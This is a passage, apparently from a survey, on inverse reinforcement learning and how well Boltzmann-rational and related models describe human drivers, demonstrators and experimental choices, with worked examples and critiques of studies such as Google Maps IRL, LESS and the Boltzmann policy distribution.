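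## What have the models achieved in practice, and what do those successes show?

Researchers tested these models early on drivers, who are also the subject of the largest application so far. In 2008, Ziebart and colleagues fitted the trajectory version of the maximum entropy model to 100,000 miles of GPS records from Pittsburgh taxis. *Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) used the records of 25 drivers to predict a driver's turn at the next junction, his route to a known destination, and his destination given the first part of his route. The last prediction applies Bayes' rule to destinations instead of rewards. For instance, a driver who passes the motorway entrance is probably not going to the airport.

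All of these predictions are about what drivers do, so the researchers could check them against the log. They had no similar way to check the fitted rewards.

### Google Maps

Barnes and colleagues (2024), in *Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps*, fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips. Rawat and Rust describe the result as a 16–24% improvement in global route quality. Route quality is the share of test trips on which the highest-reward route exactly matches the route the person took. The baseline was the fastest route, adjusted by hand-tuned penalties for features such as U-turns and unpaved roads. Worldwide, the baseline matched 42.8% of drives and the learned reward matched 49.6%, a gain of about 7 percentage points, or 16% in relative terms. The 24% figure is for mopeds and scooters, for which the researchers had no worldwide data.

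Under exact matching, a predicted route that differs from the actual one by one short street counts as a miss. Barnes and colleagues also measured overlap, the number of road segments the two routes share divided by the number that appear in either. On that measure the learned reward scored 72.1% and the baseline 69.1%, a relative gain of only 4%.

Much of the improvement came from giving almost every road segment its own adjustable number. In tests on nine metropolitan areas, a neural network without these numbers matched 46.3% of drives, and adding them raised the figure to 50.3%. Some of the numbers correct mistakes in the map. In Nottingham, the map wrongly marked a road as private because it has a gate that is never closed. Drivers used the road, so the algorithm gave the gated segment a large positive reward that offset the penalty for private roads. This reward improves the recommended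 routes, but it doesn't reflect a preference for driving past the gate. If someone later corrected the map without changing the reward, the system would send drivers down that road too often.

The trips come from people who were using the app's navigation and who often follow the route it suggests, so the fitted reward may reflect Google's earlier recommendations as well as drivers' tastes. Barnes and colleagues acknowledge that, even after careful filtering, their system will learn some rewards that don't reflect what users want.

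The training and test trips came from the same two weeks, so both sets of drivers faced much the same roads and traffic. Rewards that differ by shaping or redistribution make the same predictions under those conditions, so this test can't distinguish them. In a harder test, the researchers applied the reward learned in one region to another, and accuracy fell. They attribute the drop to local preferences, which may be right, but accuracy would also fall if the reward had been fitted to peculiarities of one region's roads.

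### A near tie between the behavioural models

The same study compared Boltzmann rationality over Q* with the maximum entropy model, which is the same as the MCE model here because the road network is deterministic. It also introduced a hybrid, receding horizon inverse planning, which computes the value of later choices with a log-sum-exp for the first H steps, as the MCE model does, and uses the value of the best route after that, as Q* does. Setting H to 1 gives Boltzmann rationality over Q*, and removing the limit on H gives the maximum entropy model.

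The results below cover the nine metropolitan areas and use the largest reward model. Log loss is the average of −log P over all trips, so lower is better.

| Behavioural model | Exact matches, cars | Exact matches, two-wheelers | Log loss, cars | Log loss, two-wheelers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann over Q* | 49.9% | 55.5% | 2.97 | 2.69 |
| Maximum entropy | 50.1% | 54.9% | 2.89 | 2.92 |
| Hybrid | 50.3% | 55.6% | 2.88 | 2.66 |

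The maximum entropy model did slightly better for cars and Boltzmann rationality for two-wheelers. The hybrid narrowly beat both on every measure and was most accurate with H = 10. Barnes and colleagues suggest that people may consider all the routes within some horizon and approximate beyond it. This is plausible, but the evidence is thin because the hybrid's lead in exact matches for cars is only about a quarter of a percentage point, and they count differences as significant at p-values of up to 0.122, well above the usual 0.05.

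Exact matches are a weak test of a behavioural model because they depend only on which route has the highest reward, so the probabilities of all the other routes make no difference. Log loss depends on the probabilities, and the two measures can disagree sharply. Under Boltzmann rationality over Q*, replacing a simple linear reward with one number per road segment raised exact matches for cars from 45.2% to 49.0%, but it also raised log loss from 3.9 to 26.8. The system recommended better routes but was much worse at describing how drivers vary. A log loss of 3.9 corresponds to a probability of about 1 in 50 for the route taken, and 26.8 to about 1 in 450 billion, although a few very bad predictions could account for much of that average.

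The maximum entropy model also caused trouble in training because of how it counts paths. Suppose every junction offers three roads onwards and each segment has a reward of −c. Each extra segment then triples the number of routes and multiplies the weight of each by e^(−c). If c is below ln 3 (about 1.10), the longer routes together outweigh the shorter ones, and the model predicts that drivers wander without ever arriving. Barnes and colleagues had this problem when rewards were close to zero, and controlled it by choosing starting values and learning rates carefully. Boltzmann rationality over Q* and the hybrid avoid it because they assume that, past a certain point, the driver takes the best route.

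Even a very low log loss would not show that drivers make mistakes, because maximum entropy IRL is a special case of a model in which they make none. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) presents this model, which, like dynamic discrete choice models, assumes that drivers always take the route that is best for them.

### Fitting a reward without full planning

Soft value iteration has to solve the whole planning problem again each time the reward changes, and it needs the transition probabilities. Both requirements are hard to meet for a robot arm with many joints. Two later methods learn from sampled behaviour instead.

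The trajectory version of the model requires Z, the sum of exp(total reward) over every possible trajectory. *Guided Cost Learning* (Finn, Levine and Abbeel, 2016) estimates Z by averaging exp(total reward)/q over trajectories that a policy generates, where q is the probability that the policy produces each one. For three routes with rewards of 2, 1 and 0, Z is 11.1. If the policy picks routes at random, a single draw gives an estimate of 22.2, 8.2 or 3.0, and these average 11.1. If the policy chooses routes in proportion to exp(reward), every draw gives exactly 11.1. The algorithm therefore alternates between improving the reward and training the policy towards that distribution.

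The transition probabilities appear both in the model's formula and in q, so they cancel, and the method does not require them. But like the trajectory version, it wrongly changes the odds of chance events. The estimate of Z also depends on the policy finding the good trajectories, and is too low if the policy misses them.

In adversarial IRL, which Fu, Luo and Levine presented in 2018, a classifier estimates the probability D that a step came from the demonstrator and not from the learner's policy. The classifier has the form

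D = exp(f) / (exp(f) + π(a | s)),

where f is a learned function of the step. The policy's training reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to f − log π(a | s), or f plus the MCE model's entropy bonus. Once the policy behaves like the demonstrator, the classifier can do no better than D = 1/2, so f equals log π(a | s). For a commuter who takes the motorway on 95% of mornings, f is −0.05 for the motorway and −3.00 for the river road. The difference is ln 19, the same gap that the MCE model gives with α = 1.

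This f is not yet a reward, because it includes the soft value of the next state. Fu and colleagues therefore split it into g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s), where the h terms have the form of potential shaping. They prove that g is the true reward up to a constant if the reward depends only on the state, each action in a given state has only one possible outcome, and the states satisfy a condition on how they connect. A commuter's choice of route violates the second condition if traffic jams occur by chance.

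Gleave and Toyer note that both methods scaled to continuous control tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. When they wrote, Bayesian IRL had worked only in fairly simple environments such as small MDPs. In more recent work on adversarial methods, Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *SD2AIL*, supplement the expert demonstrations with artificial ones from a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. They report an average return of 3,441 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, 89 more than the previous best.

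A score like this measures how well the robot hops, and a wrong reward can still produce a high score. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) gives an example. In Hopper and several similar tasks, an episode ends early if the robot falls, so longer episodes tend to be better. One popular training reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so the policy gains from every extra step, whatever it does. This reward did much better than its rivals on such tasks, but the advantage disappeared when the researchers corrected for episode length. They concluded that the bias toward longer episodes, rather than imitation of the expert, had driven much of the learning.

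### Testing on demonstrators that fit the model

When the demonstrator is simulated, researchers know the true reward and can compare it with the inferred one. But they also have to choose how the demonstrator makes mistakes, and many studies use the same rule that the learner assumes.

*MAVRL* (Baur, Metz and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that infers one reward from demonstrations, comparisons, ratings and emergency stops. The learner assumes that demonstrators follow Boltzmann rationality over Q*. The researchers created the demonstrations by sampling actions from that same rule, with β = 10 in small grid worlds and β = 5 in control tasks. They also used the learner's formulas to generate the ratings, stops and comparisons, with the Bradley–Terry rule for the comparisons.

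Baur and colleagues' results show that the inference can work well when its assumptions hold. In a grid world with a cliff, the combined feedback led to a policy as good as one trained on the true reward. But the learned reward was still far from the true one, which the policy's score alone would not have shown. The distance between them was 0.48 on EPIC, a measure that ignores differences in scale and potential shaping, where 0 means that two rewards are equivalent and about 0.71 means that they are unrelated. Scarce data may explain part of the gap, since the learner had only one demonstration in this task, along with several hundred other pieces of feedback.

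Results of this kind cannot show that people are Boltzmann-rational. A simulated commuter with β = 0.49 will sometimes take the slower road, but she will never avoid the river road for a year because she wrongly believes there are roadworks on it. Baur and colleagues tested demonstrations much noisier than the learner expected (β = 0.1 where the learner assumed 10), but the demonstrator still followed the Boltzmann rule. They acknowledge that real feedback may contain systematic biases and inconsistencies, and leave tests with people to future work.

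Some earlier experiments avoided this circularity, including Ramachandran and Amir's, which used demonstrators that had not finished learning or planned only a short way ahead. The circularity can be harder to spot in robot benchmarks. Orsini and colleagues produced their walking and running demonstrations with soft actor-critic, which trains an agent to maximise reward plus an entropy bonus. Such an agent comes close to the MCE model because it was trained on the same objective.

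### When the demonstrators are people

Orsini and colleagues also tested whether findings from artificial demonstrations hold for human ones. They trained more than 500,000 agents and varied more than 50 design choices. For two tasks, opening a door and hammering a nail with a simulated five-fingered hand, they had demonstrations from a trained agent and a human operator.

The best design depended on whether the demonstrations were artificial or human, so tuning a method on artificial data alone would have led to several wrong choices for human data. With artificial demonstrations, the training reward from adversarial IRL worked best, and giving the classifier the demonstrator's actions as well as the states helped. With human ones, the reward −log(1 − D) worked better, and leaving out the actions improved performance. Human demonstrations also required smaller classifiers and more protection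 against overfitting.

Orsini and colleagues suggest some reasons. People pause to think, so the record may show many steps of inaction and then one useful movement, all in the same state. If a person waits for 29 steps and moves on the thirtieth, Boltzmann rationality over actions implies that waiting is worth ln(29)/β, or about 3.4/β, more to her than moving. People also decided when they had finished, sometimes just before the door was fully open, while the learner's episodes always lasted 200 steps.

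That last difference comes from how the researchers set up the task, and it may explain some of the results without appeal to human psychology. The researchers also caution that two tasks are too few for general conclusions. The comparison undermines the assumption that a method that succeeds with artificial demonstrators will succeed with people. It doesn't directly test either behavioural model, because it compares designs for imitation algorithms.

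*SynthDemo-RL* (2026) compares human and artificial demonstrations as training data for a robot-control model that copies demonstrations directly, without inferring a reward. After training on human demonstrations, the model succeeded 97.7% of the time, averaged over three groups of tasks. After training on the same number of artificial demonstrations, with the same training budget, it succeeded 56.7% of the time, even though every artificial demonstration had completed its task.

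## Do people's single choices follow the Boltzmann rule?

Driving logs and robot demonstrations are a weak test of the Boltzmann rule because nobody knows what the options were worth to the people choosing. In an experiment, the researcher can set the payoffs and count how often people choose each option. Most such experiments use single choices, such as between bets, products or drawn paths.

### Mistakes become rarer as they get more costly

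People who lift two nearly equal weights sometimes misjudge which is heavier, but less often as the difference grows. Choices about money show the same pattern. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports 93,460 decisions in 2,416 simple games. In each game, a person and an unseen partner each chose between two actions, and the two choices together set their payoffs. The share of people choosing an action rose gradually with its advantage in expected payoff, whereas the optimality model predicts a jump from 0% to 100%.

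People sometimes choose the worse action even when the difference in expected reward is large. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) asked 30 people what they would do in a series of driving scenarios. When one action had a much higher expected reward than the other, participants chose it in 93% of trials.

Both results describe groups, but IRL usually needs a model of one person. If 73 drivers out of 100 always take the motorway and 27 never do, the group's choices look like those of a Boltzmann chooser who values the motorway 1/β more than the alternative, even though each driver always chooses the same way. Zhu and colleagues' participants played each game only once, so the smooth curve may reflect differences between people as well as inconsistency within each person.

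In a game, the value of an action also depends on what the other player does. McKelvey and Palfrey (1995), in *Quantal response equilibria for normal form games*, extended noisy choice to this case. In their model, each player chooses noisily and correctly expects the other's noise. An equilibrium is a set of choice probabilities in which everyone responds to everyone else in this way. With the Boltzmann rule as the noisy response, the equilibrium approaches a Nash equilibrium as the noise shrinks. (In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone.)

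Suppose Ann and Bob each show heads or tails. If both show heads, Ann wins 9, and if both show tails, she wins 1. If the coins differ, Bob wins 1. In the Nash equilibrium, Ann shows heads half the time and Bob shows heads 10% of the time. The size of Ann's prize for heads doesn't affect how often she shows heads, because her probabilities only have to keep Bob indifferent. In the noisy equilibrium with β = 1, Ann shows heads 89% of the time and Bob 31%, so a bigger prize does make her show heads more often.

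McKelvey and Palfrey fitted the model to several sets of experimental data. But Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium* (2007) that, without further assumptions, such a model can fit any behaviour in any game of this kind. A good fit is evidence only if the model could have failed to fit the data, for example because it uses the Boltzmann rule with the same β in every game.

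Zhu and colleagues ran this stricter kind of test. They scored each model on games it had not been fitted to, as a percentage of a neural network's improvement over random guessing. Nash equilibrium scored 22%, while a model with Boltzmann noise, risk aversion and players who expect their opponents to choose at random scored 82%. The gain can't be credited to noise alone, because the model also changed players' beliefs and attitudes to risk. Still, the model fit well with a single noise parameter for all 2,416 games.

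### The red bus and the blue bus

A smooth curve for pairs of options doesn't show what happens when the menu changes. The Boltzmann rule satisfies the independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA), so adding an option must leave the odds between the existing ones unchanged. Debreu's objection to IIA is now usually explained with buses. A commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is identical except for its colour. The odds between the car and the red bus must stay even, and she likes the two buses equally, so the rule predicts a third for each option. Most people would expect her to keep driving half the time and take each bus a quarter of the time.

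The error arises because the random utility derivation gives each option its own independent noise, so adding a second bus makes it more likely that at least one bus will have a higher utility than the car. But almost everything that makes her favour the bus on a given morning, such as rain or a lack of parking, applies to both buses.

In IRL, the same error distorts the inferred reward. If the commuter takes the car 50% of the time and each bus 25% of the time, an observer who lists the buses separately sees two car trips for every trip on the red bus. He will conclude that the car is worth ln 2/β more to her than either bus, or 1.4 minutes of driving at β = 0.49, although she is indifferent between them.

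Economists' standard fix is the nested logit model, which groups similar options and lets them share part of their noise. A number λ between 0 and 1 measures how independent the noise is within a group. If a car and two buses are all equally good, and the buses are grouped together, the probability of driving is 1/(1 + 2^λ). This is a third at λ = 1, where the model reduces to the Boltzmann rule. It rises to 41% at λ = 0.5 and approaches a half as λ approaches zero.

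The observer has to choose the groups in advance, and IIA still holds within each group. Overlapping options are hard to group, since a route may share its first half with one alternative and its second half with another. The observer also needs to see the person choose from different menus, because with a single menu, any value of λ can fit the same choices if the observer can adjust the rewards.

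### Decoys

The buses illustrate the similarity effect, in which a new option takes most of its share from the options it resembles. *Adding Asymmetrically Dominated Alternatives* (Huber, Payne and Puto, 1982) reported an opposite effect, called the attraction effect. People choose one option, the target, more often when a decoy is added that is clearly worse than the target but not clearly worse than the other option, the competitor.

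The attraction effect is a bigger problem for the Boltzmann rule than the red-bus/blue-bus problem because it violates regularity, the principle that adding an option can't make another one more likely. Under the Boltzmann rule, a new option only adds a term to the denominator, which makes every existing option less likely. Regularity also holds in every random utility model whose values and noise don't depend on the menu, since an option that beats everything on the longer menu also beats everything on the shorter one. Nested logit therefore can't produce the attraction effect either.

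The effect appears in some experiments but seems to depend heavily on how the experimenter presents the options. Frederick, Lee and Baskin (2014), in *The Limits of Attraction*, offered 507 people a choice between a 73% chance of $197 and a 28% chance of $516. Some of them also saw a decoy, a 23% chance of $507. When the chances appeared as numbers, the decoy raised the share choosing the $516 bet from 14% to 28%. When the chances appeared as shaded areas on a wheel, the share hardly changed (24% and 26%). In a second experiment, with 791 people and smaller prizes, the share rose from 21% to 37% with numbers but only from 34% to 35% with wheels.

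Frederick and colleagues also ran 19 tests with options that people could see, taste or recognise, such as fruit, hotel rooms and flavoured drinks. They found no attraction effect in any of them, and the target's share fell in 14. The Boltzmann rule predicts a small fall, because the decoy takes some choices from both the target and its competitor. IIA requires the odds between those two to stay the same, and in several tests they barely moved. In one test with jelly beans, the split went from 55:45 to 52:44. The clearest exception was bottled water, where adding an unappealingly named brand of spring water changed the split between a familiar spring water and its competitor from 70:30 to 52:46. This violates both IIA and regularity, but it is the opposite of an attraction effect, because the decoy hurt the option it resembled.

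Simonson, in *Vices and virtues of misguided replications*, replied that people often won't show the effect when other influences on the choice are stronger, or when they probably won't notice that the decoy is worse. He maintains that it often appears in well-designed studies and in real markets, particularly when price is one of the attributes. The dispute is about how widespread the effect is, and *Preferential attraction effects with visual stimuli* (2023) also describes recent doubts about this. This suggests that, in IRL, decoys matter more when someone compares products on a specification sheet than when they choose between roads they can see.

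Researchers have also reported a compromise effect, in which an option gains when a new one puts it in the middle of the range. A mid-priced camera might sell better once the shop stocks an expensive one. If its share of all sales rises, that also violates regularity. An observer using the Boltzmann rule would have to conclude that the customers had come to like the camera more.

### Many paths around the same side

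The bus problem is often more severe in robotics. If a person can walk around the left or the right of an obstacle, each side offers a continuum of paths, most of them nearly identical to their neighbours. A robot usually approximates this continuum with a finite sample of paths. Under the Boltzmann rule, the probability that the person goes left then depends on how many of the sampled paths go left. With one sampled path on the left and three equally good ones on the right, that probability is 25%.

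Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, proposed a correction that divides each trajectory's weight by its similarity to all the available trajectories, including itself:

P(ξ) ∝ exp(β R(ξ)) / Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′).

Here R(ξ) is the trajectory's total reward, and s(ξ, ξ′) is largest when the two trajectories have the same features. If s is 1 for identical trajectories and 0 for unrelated ones, three near-copies on the right each have a total similarity of 3, so each gets a third of its former weight and the probability of going left is 50%. If the similarity between any two of the right-hand paths is 0.5, each has a total similarity of 2 and the probability of going left is 40%.

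Bobu and colleagues measure the similarity of two trajectories, s(ξ, ξ′), with a bell-shaped function of the distance between their features. The bell's width, σ, determines how close two trajectories must be to count as similar. They set σ by maximising Σ_ξ log Σ_ξ′ s(ξ, ξ′). Taken literally, this formula is always maximised by shrinking σ towards zero, because a narrower bell has a higher peak and each trajectory is at distance zero from itself. At that limit, LESS becomes the Boltzmann rule. The usual remedy is to leave each trajectory out of its own sum when choosing σ.

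To compare the two models, Bobu and colleagues showed people a grid with an obstacle in the middle. A control group of 40 people saw one good path on each side, and 47.5% chose the left one. Another 37 people saw the same two paths plus two more on the right, equal in length and number of turns. Based on the control group's choices, the Boltzmann rule predicted that 23% of the second group would go left, and LESS predicted 47.5%. The actual share was 41%, which differed significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction.

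This evidence is fairly weak because the 41% represents only 15 of 37 people. The significance test also treated the control group's 47.5% as exact. Allowing for sampling error in both groups raises the p-value for the Boltzmann prediction to about 0.08, just above the usual 0.05 threshold. Neither model predicted that people would favour one of the three right-hand paths over the other two. A nested logit model with λ = 0.24 would match the 41% exactly, but it would use a free parameter to fit a single number.

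The correction also changes what a robot learns from a demonstration. When the sample contains many trajectories similar to the one a person chose, the Boltzmann rule gives her choice a low probability under every plausible reward, so the robot learns little from it. The robot would learn a lot from the same choice if the sample contained few similar trajectories. Bobu and colleagues tested this effect with 12 people who guided a robot arm carrying a coffee mug. They inferred each person's preferences using ten different samples of alternative trajectories and compared the results. In a task that involved keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results than the Boltzmann rule for samples of 10, 30 or 100 trajectories, but not for 300 or more. When the researchers pooled all 12 demonstrations, LESS gave less consistent results. They could not measure the accuracy of either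 method because they had no true reward to compare with.

LESS requires the robot to know which features make trajectories seem similar to people, including features that don't affect the reward. It also makes the odd prediction that adding a decoy lowers the share of the option it resembles. Suppose two options are each worth 2, β is 1, and we add a decoy worth 0 that counts as fully similar to the first. The first option's share falls from 50% to 32%, while the second's rises to 64%. This resembles the bottled water result but is the opposite of the attraction effect, and no rule that only penalises similarity can reproduce both.

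### Bets and risk

When the outcomes of a choice are uncertain, the Boltzmann rule uses expected reward. Kwon and colleagues give the example of choosing between a sure $100 and an 80% chance of $130. The bet is worth $104 on average, but people tend to take the sure amount. If reward equals money, no value of β can explain this, since the rule never gives the option with the lower expected reward more than half the probability.

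But in IRL the reward need not equal the amount of money. An observer can explain the choice by inferring that the person values $130 less than 1.25 times as much as $100, which is plausible if each extra dollar matters less than the one before. To show that the rule fails, an experimenter has to change the probabilities while keeping the prizes the same.

In *Prospect Theory* (1979), Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky asked people to choose between a sure 3,000 Israeli pounds and an 80% chance of 4,000, and 80% took the sure amount. When both chances were divided by four, leaving a 25% chance of 3,000 and a 20% chance of 4,000, 65% chose the bet on 4,000. Dividing both chances by four also divides the difference in expected reward by four, whatever the two prizes are worth. If the first choice splits 80:20, the Boltzmann rule therefore predicts that 59% of people will choose the bet on 3,000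 in the second, but only 35% did.

Prospect theory explains the reversal by probability weighting, in which people treat small chances as larger than they are and large chances as smaller. One common formula is

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ).

In 1992, Tversky and Kahneman estimated γ = 0.61 for gains. At that value, people treat an 80% chance as if it were 61%, a 25% chance as 29% and a 20% chance as 26%. Raising a chance from 80% to 100% therefore adds 39 percentage points of weight, while raising it from 20% to 25% adds only 3.

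The theory also includes loss aversion, in which a loss hurts more than an equal gain pleases. This conflicts with another property of the Boltzmann rule, that adding the same amount to every reward leaves choices unchanged. If losses count double, someone offered an even chance of gaining 15 or losing 10 will refuse. Adding 10 to every outcome gives her a choice between a sure 10 and an even chance of 25 or nothing. Neither option now involves a loss, so she may well accept the bet. To model loss aversion, an observer must therefore know which outcome she counts as neither a gain nor a loss.

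### A risk-aware robot

Kwon and colleagues compared the ordinary Boltzmann rule over expected reward, which roboticists call noisy rationality, with a "risk-aware" model that uses prospect-theory values instead, so that the probability of an action is proportional to exp(β × its subjective value). In their driving scenario, people returning a rental car could stop at a yellow light and pay a late fee, or drive on and risk a $500 fine. Most people chose to stop both when the light had a 95% chance of turning red and when it had a 5% chance, although at 5% driving on had the higher expected reward. The two models fitted about equally well at 95%, but only the risk-aware one fitted at 5%.

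In a second task, people built a tower of cups with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stood, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average. Most of the 50 people who answered an online survey chose the stable tower. Ten others built towers with the real robot and chose the stable one in 75% of trials. When the robot used the noisily rational model, it predicted that they would build the unstable tower and often reached for the same cup as they did. They finished faster when it used the risk-aware model.

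The experiment shows that the robot benefits from expecting cautious choices, but it doesn't show that people weight probabilities. The risk-aware model has six parameters, and the other model has one. In the survey, the researchers fitted both models to a single split of responses between two towers and measured the error on that same split. An ordinary Boltzmann rule would also favour the stable tower if people valued points by their square root, because √20 is 4.5 and 20% of √105 is 2.0. Kwon and colleagues acknowledge that the extra parameters could lead to overfitting when data are scarce. They also note that the robot has to know the rewards and probabilities. In IRL, the rewards are usually unknown at the start.

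### Ten thousand pairs of bets

Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021), in *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, had enough data to separate these explanations. They collected choices for 9,831 pairs of bets, more than 30 times as many as any earlier study. According to the documentation for *choices13k*, the public version of the data, each person chose five times between the same two bets. The researchers fitted a series of models, using neural networks to find the best-fitting curves, and tested them on pairs not used in the fitting.

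The simplest of these models was a softmax over expected utility, which is the Boltzmann rule with the reward for each amount of money fitted to the data. It correctly predicted the more popular bet in 81.41% of pairs. Adding the best probability-weighting curve, as in prospect theory, raised this only to 82.33%. The curve was also much less pronounced than earlier studies had found, which Peterson and colleagues attribute partly to the wider range of bets. Kahneman and Tversky's reversal does violate the rule, but correcting for it improves predictions only slightly across thousands of varied bets.

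The largest gain came from letting the value of one bet depend on the other. A neural network that allowed this reached 84.81% accuracy. Part of its advantage may come from a β that varies from pair to pair, since multiplying both values by the same number has the same effect as changing β. But changing β never alters which bet the model favours, so it can't explain the higher accuracy. People seem to judge an amount of money partly by what else is on offer, even when there are only two options and IIA is not being tested.

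Peterson and colleagues then built a simpler model that chooses between two utility curves and two weighting curves, depending on the pair of bets, and it reached 84.15%. When every outcome of one bet is better than every outcome of the other, the model gives the worse bet a fixed probability of being chosen, regardless of the gap in value. This fixes a flaw in the Boltzmann rule, under which someone with a β of 1 per dollar would take $9 over $10 in 27% of choices. Hardly anyone would turn down $10 for $9, though people may well choose the bet with the lower average that often when two complicated bets differ by a dollar on average.

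### Some choices are harder than others

So how often people err depends on how hard it is to see which option is better, as well as on the difference in value. Zhu and colleagues found the same in their games. In one of their models, each player assumes that her opponent expects her to choose at random. The model has two noise levels, one for the player's own choices and one for the choices she expects from her opponent. It scored 86% when these levels were the same in every game, and 96% when a neural network set them for each game. Zhu and colleagues also built an index of a game's complexity from features such as how much the payoffs vary. People took longer over more complex games (a correlation of 0.21), and in a follow-up experiment they also felt less sure of their choices in them (0.24). These correlations are modest, but they support the idea that the extra noise comes from difficulty.

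An observer who assumes a fixed β will mistake the difficulty of a choice for indifference to its outcome. Suppose a commuter can save six minutes at each of two junctions by taking the faster road. She takes it 95% of the time at a simple fork, but 73% of the time at a confusing interchange with a dozen signs. The observer will infer that saving six minutes is worth only a third as much to her at the interchange. Letting β vary by junction would avoid this mistake, but the observer can't separate β from the size of the reward using only a log of her choices. Zhu and colleagues could estimate the noise in each game only because they had set the payoffs themselves.

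## Do people's errors over a whole task look like independent noise?

A demonstration usually contains many choices in a row, so a behavioural model must also describe how one error relates to the next. Boltzmann rationality over actions and the MCE model both treat each error as independent of earlier ones. If a person takes the right action on 95% of steps, independently each time, she completes 50 steps without a mistake in about 8% of attempts. Her chance of getting a particular step wrong is 5% each day, even if she got it wrong the day before, so the chance that she gets it wrong five days running is about one in three million.

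A person with fixed habits can have nearly the same error rate as someone whose errors are independent, but behave quite differently. If she gets the same two or three steps wrong every day, she never completes the task without a mistake, and anyone who has watched her once can predict where she will go wrong next time.

### The same wrong route every day

Laidlaw and Dragan (2022), in *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution*, give the example of someone who can walk to work by route A, B or C, with rewards of 4, 5 and 1. She takes route A for four days. On the fifth day, an observer who knows the rewards and uses the Boltzmann rule with β = 1 still predicts route B with a probability of 72%, as on the first day.

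No value of β raises the probability of A above 36%, because lowering β takes probability away from B but gives much of it to C. Lerner (2024), in *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality*, proposes letting β vary from state to state, but the walker makes her choice in a single state, so the same limit applies.

Laidlaw and Dragan's alternative treats a whole policy as the option that a person chooses:

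P(π) ∝ exp(β × J(π)),

where J(π) is the expected total reward of following policy π. They call this the Boltzmann policy distribution. Good policies are still exponentially more likely than bad ones, but the person sticks to the policy she has, so each action reveals something about the next. The observer updates the distribution with Bayes' rule as he watches.

In the route example, a policy is a mix of routes, such as A on 80% of days and B on 20%. Suppose β is 1 and every mix is equally plausible before we account for the rewards. Before the first day, the model gives B a probability of 46% and A 35%. One morning on route A raises the probability of A to 52%, and four mornings raise it to 73%, the figure Laidlaw and Dragan report.

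The example assumes that the observer knows the rewards. In IRL he has to estimate them. Her past choices therefore change his predictions even under the Boltzmann rule, but only by changing his estimate of the reward. He will eventually predict route A correctly, because he will have concluded that she prefers it.

### Two cooks in a small kitchen

Laidlaw and Dragan tested their model on Overcooked, a video game in which two players cook and deliver soup together. They used recordings of pairs of people playing in three kitchens. Each recording has about 1,200 steps over three minutes. At every step, each model predicted a player's next action from the game so far. The rival model they call Boltzmann rationality is the MCE policy for the game's known reward.

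They drew 50,000 policies from an approximation of the policy distribution, simulated a game with each one, and trained a neural network to predict the next action in those games. Although the network learned from no human play, it predicted real players' actions almost as well as a model trained to copy other people's recorded games. The MCE policy did no better than random guessing in any of the three kitchens.

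Mistakes don't account for all of that gap. Most of the recorded actions were "stay", which does nothing, and a model can score well just by predicting it often. This is why a network trained on random policies, with no information about the reward, seemed to rival the policy distribution. When Laidlaw and Dragan left out the "stay" actions, that network predicted poorly and the MCE policy improved, although it still predicted less well than both the policy distribution and the copying model.

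The choice of β also matters. Laidlaw and Dragan set it to 10, the noisiest setting at which their simulated players earned more than almost nothing, and didn't fit it to the human games. Since β = 0 is the same as random guessing, the best-fitting value would have done at least as well as that. But a lower β would also have predicted that people deliver hardly any soup. In the recordings, players repeatedly take the same unhelpful action when they return to the same situation, while the MCE policy keeps predicting a different one.

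Two further results help explain the policy distribution's success. Predictions improved when policies that nearly always take the same action in a given state started with more weight than others, which suggests that players were consistent. In a simulated task, walkers went around an obstacle to an apple tree and back. The policy distribution predicted their routes better than the MCE policy did, even when they picked a side at random on each trip. This is because the walkers never turned back halfway, while the MCE policy, which has noise at every step, always leaves some chance that they will.

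Better prediction improved cooperation less than one might expect. Artificial partners trained with the policy distribution cooperated better with a simulated human than partners trained with the MCE policy, but letting them remember the human's earlier actions made little difference. Laidlaw and Dragan suspect that partners with this memory are hard to train. They also assumed that the reward was known, and left inferring rewards with their model to later work.

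### Looking a few moves ahead

Limited foresight, like habit, can make a person repeat the same error. Suppose one move earns 2 now but leads to a loss of 10 three steps later, while the alternative earns 1. A person who looks only two steps ahead misses the loss and takes the first move every time. With no discounting, Q* is −8 for that move and 1 for the alternative, so Boltzmann rationality gives the first move less than half the probability at any positive β.

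*Adaptive planning depth in human problem-solving* describes phone puzzles built to have this structure. People trace a path through a grid to collect gems, without passing through any point twice. Always going to the nearest gem works in some puzzles but leads to a dead end in others, where players have to plan as many as eight gems ahead.

*Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) estimated how far ahead people look in a larger game. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of four rows and nine columns, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game has about 12 million billion unfinished positions, so nobody can plan it through to the end. The researchers used a model that gives each position a rough score based on patterns of pieces, then searches the most promising continuations. The model sometimes omits a pattern,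 and its scores contain noise. They fitted it separately to each of 40 people, and it correctly predicted 41% of the moves left out of the fitting.

The fitted planning depth was four to six moves, counting both players' moves, but that number depends on an assumption about when people stop thinking. The estimates were lower when van Opheusden and colleagues let the model stop once further search was unlikely to change its decision, and players also tended to report looking less far ahead. There is better evidence that the measure reflects real planning, because when 30 other people had 5, 10 or 20 seconds per move, the estimated depth rose with the time available. Their results didn't improve, though, because with more time they also overlooked patterns more often.

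The estimate also comes from people who had played for hours. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* therefore models an expert as a search about five moves deep, and compares this with a simpler model of how people approach a game they have never played.

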